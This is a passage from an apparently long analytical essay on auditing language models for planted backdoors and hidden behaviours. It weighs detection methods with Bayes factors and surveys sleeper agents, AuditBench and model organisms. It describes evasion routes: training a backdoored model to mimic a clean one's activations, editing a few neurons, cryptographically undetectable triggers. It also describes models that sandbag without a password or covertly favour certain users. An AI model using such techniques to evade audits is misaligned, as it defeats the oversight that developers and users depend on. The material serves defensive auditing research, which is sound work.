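Antoun and colleagues tried to approximate a blind audit by training autoencoders on text from which they had removed the trigger. These autoencoders still contained fairly good detectors, with a best F1 of 0.82 for French and 0.91 for German, and features that could switch the language of more than 90% of ordinary prompts. But the team used triggered prompts to pick the detectors, and a feature that switches the model into French isn't suspicious in a bilingual model. Antoun and colleagues conclude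 that finding the route from the trigger to the behaviour still requires examples with the trigger.

Lasnier and colleagues used made-up Latin phrases as triggers, but their comparison prompts were ordinary text and translation requests without such phrases. Some detectors may therefore respond to odd Latin in general. This might also explain why the larger model had features that responded to both the French and the German trigger in 13 of the 27 layers where the team could make the comparison. If those features respond to planted triggers as such, they would be much more useful to an auditor, but this experiment can't separate the two possibilities.

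### Training a reference model to imitate the suspect

Activation-matched finetuning does not require the auditor to know the trigger or the hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, which tested the method on the Harry Potter backdoor among others, starts from a second model that the auditor believes to be clean. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run about 10,000 ordinary prompts through the suspect and record its activations at the last token of each prompt, in every layer.
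2. Fine-tune the clean model until its activations on those prompts are as close as possible to the suspect's. The result is the reference model.
3. Run a larger and more varied set of prompts through both models and measure how far their activations differ on each one.
4. Rank the prompts by this difference and read the ones at the top.

The fine-tuning minimises the sum, over prompts and layers, of the squared distance between the two lists of activations. For the ranking, the score that usually worked better was

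score(x) = the sum over layers of (1 − the cosine of the angle between the two lists),

which is zero if both lists point in the same direction in every layer.

The method relies on the trigger being rare, which normally keeps a backdoor hidden. If the 10,000 prompts do not contain the trigger, the reference model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour but gets no examples of its hidden behaviour. The two models then differ most on prompts where the suspect behaves in ways those 10,000 didn't reveal.

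The team ran every suspect model on the same 518 groups of ten prompts, most about everyday subjects. They also measured scores on prompts with the real trigger and on near misses, which resembled the trigger but didn't set off the hidden behaviour. The scores below are in standard deviations above the average for ordinary prompts.

| Trigger | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
| --- | --- | --- |
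| Obsession with Harry Potter | 204 | 3.7 |
| Two lines from *Romeo and Juliet* around the prompt | 205 | 33 |
| The deployment string of a sleeper agent | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| A user who reveals emotional distress | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| A claim to work for the federal government, with a question about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The second column is more useful to an auditor, who is unlikely to include the exact trigger in her questions. In the Harry Potter model, a group of ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and ranked first of the 518. None of these questions needed to express the obsession that triggers the behaviour. An auditor who read only the model's answers would probably have seen nothing odd, but she would have known from the ranking to investigate Harry Potter.

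The method widens coverage because a test can count even if it only comes near the trigger. This can greatly raise d(t) for meaningful triggers, since ordinary prompts often touch on related subjects. It does little for a random password, which has no related subjects. According to the paper, the method is not expected to find an arbitrary memorised string from ordinary prompts.

The look-elsewhere effect applies to this ranking too. If scores in a clean model followed a bell curve, about 1.6 of 518 groups would exceed 2.74 by chance. A group about obsession with fictional franchises scored 2.74, and the paper gives it as another example of a signal. By the same calculation, the chance of any group reaching 6.1 is below one in a million, although real scores may be extreme more often than a bell curve predicts.

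The prompts also favoured the method somewhat. A language model wrote most of the groups without being told that any backdoor existed, but the experimenters specified a few that were close to the triggers. They would expect any large collection to include these groups, which is reasonable for Harry Potter but harder to judge for less popular subjects.

The team also tried the method on models without a planted trigger of the usual kind. It worked well on a model that deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless given a password. The password would have been very hard to guess, but multiple-choice questions as a group stood out by 12.7 standard deviations. The signal was weak (0.85 standard deviations) for suspected political censorship in the Chinese model DeepSeek-7B.

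An attacker who knows about the method can train the backdoored model to keep its activations close to those of the clean one. The team tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor and reports that the training hid the signal only by damaging the backdoor. In one version, the hidden behaviour appeared on 48% of triggered prompts instead of all of them, and the Harry Potter group fell in the ranking from first to 31st. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would have missed it, and an attacker might well accept a trigger that works half the time. But the behaviour also appeared on 8% of prompts that should not have triggered it, so ordinary testing would have had a better chance of finding it.

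The comparison depends on having a clean reference model. If the reference has the same backdoor, perhaps because both models came from one poisoned ancestor, the difference between them may disappear. If the reference is only a distant relative, the two may differ for reasons unrelated to tampering. The paper found that models from the same family with different safety training can handle sensitive requests differently, and it offers no formal way to distinguish that from tampering.

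The method produces a ranking instead of a verdict, and the paper doesn't report how often an auditor reading it would flag a clean model or miss a backdoored one. Without those two rates, we can't calculate a Bayes factor for an unremarkable ranking. To estimate them, somebody would have to give auditors rankings from both kinds of model without saying which was which. According to the paper, a clean result does not prove the absence of hidden behaviour.

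### Comparing the weights with a trusted original

If a suspect model is supposed to be an exact copy of a published one, the auditor can compare the two files. A match rules out any backdoor added to the copy, whatever its trigger, without running any prompts. Suppose she thinks a backdoor has a 10% probability and is equally likely to come from the original developer or from someone who altered the copy. A clean copy would match, but a backdoored one would match only if the original had the backdoor too, so a match halves the odds of a backdoor and lowers its probability to 5.3%.

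Comparing a copy's weights with the original's is harder if someone has legitimately fine-tuned the copy, because many weights will then differ. Lazarus, a technique demonstrated by Microsoft researchers, creates a backdoor by editing weights directly, without training. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons was enough. The model behaved normally in standard safety evaluations, but a trigger such as a change of date could make an agent run an attacker's code. Microsoft had not seen anyone use the technique in a real attack.

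Such an edit is easy to miss from outside but may be conspicuous in the weights, because it makes large changes to a few weights, while fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many. Microsoft therefore recommends comparing every version of a model with its claimed original before deployment and after each update. It also found that advanced AI agents could spot unusual edits when asked to look for them. Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the researchers, said that reliable detection still requires the original weights, and that no scan can prove a model safe beyond any doubt.

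Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, criticised the recommendation to use AI agents as auditors. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, he objected that Microsoft's article gave no detection rates, false-positive rates or costs. He also argued that catching experimental edits does not show that the agents would catch an attacker who designed around them.

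The auditor's calculation depends on the missing rates. If the agents detect 90% of edited models and flag 1% of clean ones, a report of no suspicious edits multiplies the odds of such an edit by about 0.10. If they detect only 30%, the factor is about 0.71. Without either rate, she can say that the report should lower her odds, but not by how much.

The same comparison may also miss backdoors that come from poisoned training data. Ordinary fine-tuning creates these backdoors, so the weight changes behind them could be as diffuse as any others. Khilar ranks tokens by how strongly fine-tuning changed the weights that respond to them, in an attempt to find a trigger among such changes. This method also needs the earlier weights. If the pretraining data was already poisoned, there is usually no clean original to compare with.

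### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Every method so far depends on some trace that a backdoor leaves in the model. Cryptographers have shown that an attacker can backdoor certain kinds of model without leaving any trace that someone could find in a reasonable time. Goldwasser and colleagues proved the main results in 2022, and *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (Collins, Cumberland and colleagues, 2026) summarises them.

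A backdoor is undetectable in this sense if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean one noticeably better than by guessing. Goldwasser and colleagues proved two versions, for auditors with different access:

- If the auditor can only send inputs and see outputs, an attacker can put an undetectable backdoor into any class of model. The proof assumes that digital signatures are secure.
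- If she also has all the weights and the training data, an attacker can still do it for a simple kind of classifier called random Fourier features. This proof assumes that a mathematical problem called continuous learning with errors is hard.

The problem in the second assumption is to distinguish pure random noise from noise with a faint regular pattern in a secret direction. Nobody has proved this hard, but other researchers have shown that an efficient solution would also solve problems that much of modern cryptography relies on.

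These results have a simple consequence for the Bayes factor. Let E be any result of an efficient test, and let ν be the tiny amount by which its probabilities under H1 and H0 can differ. Then

Bayes factor = P(E | H1) / P(E | H0), which lies between 1 − ν/P(E | H0) and 1 + ν/P(E | H0).

Unless E almost never happens with clean models, the factor by which it changes the odds of this kind of backdoor is practically 1. Clean results from any feasible audit would then leave those odds almost unchanged, even if the auditor had every weight.

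Collins and colleagues built the second kind of backdoor with ordinary scientific software. Their classifier had 64 inputs and 1,200 random features. It classified 68.8% of normal inputs correctly, compared with 68.4% for a clean classifier. With the secret key, an attacker could reverse 86.9% of its decisions, or more than 99% after a change of settings. A false key reversed about half, as expected by chance. None of their six statistical tests found a significant difference between the backdoored and clean models.

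That is weaker evidence of undetectability than it sounds. To check that their tests were powerful enough, the team ran them on pairs of clean models and again found no differences, which shows that the tests seldom give false positives. To show that the tests can detect a backdoor, the team would have had to run them on one known to be detectable. Collins and colleagues also say that they did not test the hardness assumption and that their models may be too small for it to apply.

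This classifier also differs greatly from a language model. Its random features stay fixed after they are drawn, which gives an attacker a place to hide a pattern. A language model's weights also start out random, but training changes them. The attacker activates the classifier's backdoor by adding a small fixed amount to a list of continuous numbers, while a language model's users supply words. Goldwasser and colleagues had only a preliminary result of this kind for simple neural networks with one hidden layer.

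The version for auditors without the weights is more general and in principle includes language models. But the attacker would have to build a cryptographic check into the model, which someone who can only publish poisoned web pages probably couldn't do.

Srivastava proves a related limit for an evaluator who sees only outputs, assuming that trapdoor functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret. Someone who holds the secret can then put the trigger into every prompt in real use, while an efficient evaluator without it can do no better than guess whether the model is safe. This result covers triggers that are rare in tests but common in use, a case that the hash-defined triggers could not cover.

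Srivastava points out that the theorem holds only if the evaluator can't compute the function even in the easy direction. If she could, she could construct a trigger herself. The weights contain the function, so the theorem doesn't rule out that an auditor who has them could extract and use it, however difficult that might be in practice. Srivastava proves that such models exist mathematically but doesn't build one.

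### When a random trigger can be recognised as it arrives

Monitoring also has positive results. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses the game from ARC's post on deceptive alignment, in which the trigger is random and the defender has to recognise it when it arrives. A class of functions is defendable if the defender can do this with high enough probability.

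They prove that a class of functions is efficiently defendable if it is efficiently learnable, meaning that an algorithm can learn a good approximation of any function in the class from a manageable number of random examples. A defender can use the suspect function to label many random inputs, learn a new function from those labels, and compare the two functions on the input that has just arrived. The random inputs almost certainly didn't include the trigger, so the new function should give the clean answer even if the new input is the trigger. If the suspect function gives a different answer, the input is probably the trigger.

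Activation-matched finetuning is a similar method that uses a reference model instead of the learned function and activations instead of answers. It has no comparable guarantee, because nobody has shown that language models are efficiently learnable in the required sense.

A defender doesn't always need to learn the whole function. Christiano and colleagues show that for decision trees of moderate size, which reach an answer through a branching series of simple questions, detecting the trigger is strictly easier than learning the function. But for circuits of moderate size, which include almost any practical program, no efficient defence works in general. The proof assumes that an attacker can obfuscate a program so thoroughly that nobody can tell which of two equivalent versions it came from.

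A language model is closer to a circuit than to a small decision tree, so the negative result is more relevant. It rules out an efficient monitor that works for every possible circuit, including ones an attacker has deliberately scrambled. Ordinary training doesn't scramble a model in this way, and the defection probes suggest that it can leave the difference between triggered and harmless prompts easy to detect. A monitor could therefore work well on most backdoored language models and still fail against an attacker with enough skill and full control of the weights.

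The positive results also depend on ARC's assumption that the trigger is random. An attacker or a deceptive model could choose a trigger for which the defender's learned approximation is worst.

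## How do the different kinds of evidence combine for one model?

An auditor can combine clean results from prompting, a scan and a comparison of the weights by multiplying their Bayes factors, as long as she does so separately for each kind of trigger. In the example below, the three results lower the probability of a backdoor from 2% to 0.68%. Most of the remaining probability comes from kinds of trigger that the methods tend to miss. The estimate also depends on detection rates that researchers measured on deliberately backdoored models, and those rates may not hold for other models.

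### An audit with invented figures

The figures in this audit are invented. A company wants to use a fine-tuned version of a published language model, and the auditor has the weights of both. From what she knows about the supplier, she puts the probability of a backdoor at 2%. If there is one, she thinks the trigger has a 40% chance of being a fixed string, a 35% chance of being a topic or date, and a 20% chance of being a compound condition, such as two topics together. She leaves 5% for a trigger the attacker hid with cryptography.

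She then runs three checks and finds nothing wrong:

- Her prompts have a coverage of 0.01 for fixed strings, 0.30 for topics and dates, 0.02 for compound conditions and 0 for cryptographic triggers. A clean model always passes.
- Her scanner looks for memorised strings. Its sensitivity is 0.8 for fixed strings, 0.1 for topics and dates, and 0 for the rest. A clean model passes 95% of the time.
- Her comparison with the original weights has a sensitivity of 0.5 for every kind except the cryptographic one, where it is 0.2. A clean model passes 90% of the time.

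A backdoored model passes each check with probability one minus that check's coverage or sensitivity. Multiplying along each row of the table gives the probability that a backdoored model has that kind of trigger and passes all three checks.

| Kind of trigger | Trigger prior | Passes prompts | Passes scan | Passes weight comparison | Product | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
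| Fixed string | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.0396 | 14% |
| Topic or date | 0.35 | 0.70 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1103 | 38% |
| Compound condition | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0980 | 34% |
| Cryptographically hidden | 0.05 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.0400 | 14% |
| Total | 1.00 | | | | 0.2879 | 100% |

A backdoored model therefore passes everything with probability 0.2879. A clean one does so with probability 0.95 × 0.90, or 0.855. The Bayes factor is 0.2879/0.855, or 0.337, and the odds fall from 0.0204 to 0.0069. The same calculation after each check gives:

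| Clean results so far | Probability if backdoored | Probability if clean | Bayes factor so far | Probability of a backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.00% |
| Prompts | 0.887 | 1 | 0.887 | 1.78% |
| Prompts and scan | 0.546 | 0.95 | 0.574 | 1.16% |
| All three | 0.288 | 0.855 | 0.337 | 0.68% |

The last column of the first table shows how probable each kind of trigger is if the model still has a backdoor. Fixed strings made up 40% of the trigger prior and now make up 14%, while compound conditions have risen from 20% to 34%. The probability of a cryptographic backdoor has only fallen from 0.10% to 0.095%, but its share has almost tripled because the other kinds have become so much less probable.

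The order of the checks doesn't affect the final 0.68%, but it does affect how much each one seems to contribute. The scan multiplied the odds by 0.65. If it had come first, it would have multiplied them by 0.68, because the prompts would not yet have ruled out any of the topics and dates that the scanner usually misses.

The sensitivities of 0 are slightly unrealistic. A scanner that can't detect compound triggers should still flag about 5% of the models that have them, as it does with clean models. Replacing the zeros with 0.05 changes the result only from 0.68% to 0.67%.

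### Which inputs matter most

The auditor can find out which of her guesses deserve more work by changing them one at a time.

| Change | Final probability |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.68% |
| Prior of 20% instead of 2% | 7.8% |
| Prior of 0.2% instead of 2% | 0.07% |
| Half of the trigger prior is cryptographic | 1.25% |
| Weight comparison tells her nothing | 1.16% |
| Weight comparison catches 90% of the first three kinds | 0.21% |
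| Scanner catches 40% of fixed strings | 0.87% |
| Scanner catches every fixed string | 0.59% |
| Prompts cover 60% of topics and dates | 0.57% |
| Neither the scan nor the weight comparison ever raises a false alarm | 0.58% |

The starting probability matters most. Changing it tenfold changes the answer about tenfold, while the largest effect of any other change in the table is to divide the answer by about three. Spending an hour finding out who fine-tuned the model could therefore help more than using a better scanner.

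The weight comparison matters most because it has some chance of catching every kind of backdoor. Perfecting the string scanner would have little effect because fixed strings already account for only a small part of the remaining probability. If the auditor wrote new prompts that covered half of the compound conditions, the probability would fall to 0.57%, slightly lower than with a perfect scanner.

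As with any clean result, false alarms hardly matter: removing them altogether would only lower the probability to 0.58%.

### Two methods that miss the same backdoors

Suppose the auditor buys a second scanner with the same sensitivities as the first, and it also finds nothing. The second scanner's sensitivity, averaged over the original trigger prior, is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.35 × 0.1 = 0.355. If she treated this result as independent of the others, she would multiply the odds by 0.645/0.95 and report a probability of 0.46%.

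That would be a mistake, because the first scan has already ruled out most of the fixed strings, which are what the second scanner is good at finding. Working through the four kinds separately gives 0.61%. Even this figure assumes that the two scanners miss different fixed-string models. If they work the same way and always give the same result, the second scan adds nothing and the probability stays at 0.68%.

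The three original checks could overlap too. The scanner and the weight comparison might both catch backdoors that leave strong traces and both miss well-made ones. In the extreme case, within each kind of trigger, the more sensitive method catches every backdoored model that the other catches. The probability that a backdoored model passes both is then one minus the higher sensitivity, and the audit ends at 0.80% instead of 0.68%.

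Detectors that look for triggered inputs can miss the same backdoor. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) compared its own method with detectors that look for unusual activations. With a simple trigger, all the methods did well once the model had learned the backdoor thoroughly. With a trigger that required the model to infer the user's job from context, two of the activation-based detectors were close to chance, while the paper's own method was almost perfect. An operator who used those two detectors together might have wrongly treated their results as independent evidence that the model was safe.

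The best evidence on how auditing tools succeed and fail together comes from Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026). They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. Some versions learned the behaviour from invented documents describing it and others from example conversations. The team then used either a weaker or a stronger method to train the models not to disclose their hidden behaviours. An AI agent investigated each model with various tools and had ten guesses at the behaviour.

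Across the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on the easiest group of models (documents and the weaker training against confession) and 22.2% of the time on the hardest (conversations and the stronger training). On the hardest group, 9 of 12 tools did worse than ordinary chatting, and none beat it by more than 2.1 percentage points.

To see how much this matters, suppose a model is equally likely to resemble either group and an auditor makes ten attempts. If she used the average success rate of about 37% for every attempt, she would put the probability of ten failures at 1.0%. But if the attempts are independent only within each group, the probability is

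0.5 × (1 − 0.513)^10 + 0.5 × (1 − 0.222)^10 = 0.041,

which is four times as high. Nearly all of it comes from the hard models.

Some of the tools did complement each other. In one hidden behaviour, much like a backdoor, the model gave only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Ordinary chatting rarely revealed this, and no tool that examined the model's internals helped. But when the agent made the model write the user's side of many conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another. An auditor gains more from a method that detects models her other methods miss than from one with a slightly higher average success rate.

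### Do detection rates carry over to other models?

Researchers usually measure sensitivities on model organisms, which are models they train to have a known fault. This is hard to avoid, because calculating a detection rate requires knowing which models are backdoored. But the training may make the fault unusually easy to find.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found such an effect in 33 model organisms. The experimenters ran random web text through each organism and the model it came from, then compared the activations on the first five tokens. The text was unrelated to the organism's training, but the differences still revealed what the training was about. For example, a model trained on false facts about baking produced differences associated with words such as "culinary". An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good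 at identifying the broad purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models.

The paper attributes the traces to overfitting on a narrow set of examples, and mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the traces. An attacker could do the same, so a detection rate measured on the original organisms might greatly overstate the chance of detecting the attacker's model.

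In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the training method affects how easily a tool finds a quirk. They gave small models three harmless quirks, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. Within each family of models, they adjusted the training so that the versions showed the quirk about equally often when the relevant subject came up, so any large difference in how easily a tool found the quirk was mostly due to the training method.

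One of their tools was an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. It led to the right quirk 41.1% of the time in models that learned the quirk directly. The team also trained "student" models from a different family on these models' outputs. The students showed the quirk about as strongly in their visible behaviour, but the oracle led to the right quirk only 16.3% of the time. The rate was 5.6% for students of models that had learned the quirk by comparing better and worse answers.

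If the auditor's scanner and weight comparison were also two and a half times less sensitive than she thought, her audit would end at about 1.4% instead of 0.68%. Szablewski and colleagues used different tools on models with only about a billion parameters, so this only illustrates the effect of such a drop. They also found that mixing in unrelated data was a less reliable way to hide a quirk than earlier work suggested. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, it made detection substantially harder in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four.

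Model organisms can also have obvious faults that a real backdoored model might not have. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* examined smaller AuditBench models trained on documents about a fictional AI system called PRISM-4. About 15% of 18,584 outputs mentioned PRISM-4 or its fictional developer. In a sample of 300 such outputs, 41% were unrelated to the prompt, and about half of those also described the hidden behaviour.

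A commenter on the post reported that a tool for detecting this kind of leakage found the hidden behaviour in 73% of cases on AuditBench, more than any other tool tested so far. The commenter warned that future deceptive models would not leak this way, so such results could make a tool seem better than it is. Other commenters thought that Arcadia had exaggerated the damage to the models. One said that some of the apparent faults probably came from using a chat format without reasoning, and that AuditBench's main results came from the larger Llama models.

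Damage doesn't always make detection easier. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) re-examined 19 of the models from *The Model Organism Lottery* with the logit lens, a method that translates a model's internal activations into words. The logit lens worked better on models that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Its sensitivity on badly damaged organisms could therefore understate its sensitivity on a realistic model, so the published rates can't be corrected by simply lowering them all.

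Tests on new models have had mixed results:

- *SpecGuard* (2026) reports that a detector of triggered prompts kept an AUROC of at least 0.982 on three datasets, and that its signal also carried over to other training methods and model families. But these were planted backdoors of a standard type, and the method works while a model is in use, so it does not provide a sensitivity for an audit with an unknown trigger.
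- *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 AuditBench models and kept the seven that passed a check, specified in advance, that they clearly showed their hidden behaviour. The method worked on all seven. This is encouraging, but if seven models were a random sample, a true success rate as low as 65% would still produce seven successes 5% of the time. The check also left out models with weaker behaviour, which might be harder to detect.
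- Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, summarise a multi-year US government research programme on backdoor detection. Methods that worked on one type of AI, such as image recognition, often failed on another, such as language processing. Methods that looked for statistical oddities in the weights became much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion held up better, but the report describes large language models as an unsolved problem.

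The auditor should therefore give most weight to tests on models similar to hers in size, family and probable training. If she has only one published rate from one kind of organism, she should consider a wide range of sensitivities.

### Do sleeper agents tell us about deception that arises naturally?

So far the question has been whether findings from one planted backdoor apply to another. A deeper disagreement is whether findings from planted backdoors apply to models that learn to deceive without anyone intending it.

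A commenter on Redwood Research's blog said that the sleeper-agent results were not very relevant to this kind of deception and seemed more like normal backdoor research. For comparison, if someone trained a model to be kind in one narrow situation and the kindness survived later training, few people would conclude that kindness in AI systems is generally hard to remove.

The sceptics also have a reason to expect natural deception to look different. A model that had developed its own goal would presumably act on it in any situation that offered a good opportunity, and so would have a large and varied activation region. An auditor might then be more likely to find one of those situations, and safety training would have more chances to change the behaviour. But a capable model could recognise the auditor's attempts as tests, which a model that only responds to a date can't do.

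Hubinger defends the experiments in The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*. He distinguishes two threats. The first is an attacker who plants a backdoor. The objection has little force there, because the team did roughly what an attacker would do. The second is a deceptively aligned model, which he compares to a job applicant who pretends to care about a company to get hired.

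For this second threat, Hubinger says the experiments tested whether developers could deal with such a model if one arose. He thinks the evidence on how likely one is to arise is very weak, though slightly suggestive of deception.

He also argues that the details of the results are informative. Some people had expected training to eliminate deception because deception requires extra work from the model, but in these experiments the largest models kept their backdoors best. The team was most surprised that adversarial training failed to remove the backdoor.

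Hubinger seems right that one model that keeps its backdoor through safety training is enough to show that such training can fail. But an auditor needs a detection rate, and a rate measured on planted backdoors applies to natural deception only if the two leave similar traces. Anthropic acknowledges that its sleeper-agent research, including the probes, provides little information about what naturally deceptive models would look like inside.

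*Narrow finetuning is different* argues that training on a narrow set of examples can make a behaviour unusually prominent inside a model, and easier to remove than one learned in ordinary training. In one example, a model trained to believe a false fact seemed to represent that fact internally even before anyone asked about it. But the post also notes that a real schemer's tendencies might be prominent and easy to remove too, and that some customers of AI companies train models narrowly. Model organisms may be quite realistic stand-ins for a model that an anonymous uploader has fine-tuned.

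### Allowing for doubt about the detection rates

The auditor can include this doubt in the calculation. Suppose she thinks that, if her model is backdoored, there is an even chance that the organisms are a good guide to it. If they aren't, she assumes that the scan and the weight comparison would pass it as often as they pass a clean model. She keeps the same figures for her prompts. The probability that a backdoored model passes all three checks is then

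0.5 × 0.288 + 0.5 × 0.887 × 0.855 = 0.523.

Dividing by the 0.855 for a clean model gives a Bayes factor of 0.61, and the audit ends at 1.23%.

Adding more methods would not get the auditor's probability of a backdoor below about 0.9% if their sensitivities were measured on the same organisms. Even if those methods ruled out every backdoor that resembles the organisms, the half of the probability assigned to other backdoors would remain. To go lower, she would need prompts that cover more of the possible triggers, detection rates from models that other people had backdoored in different ways, or better evidence about the supplier.
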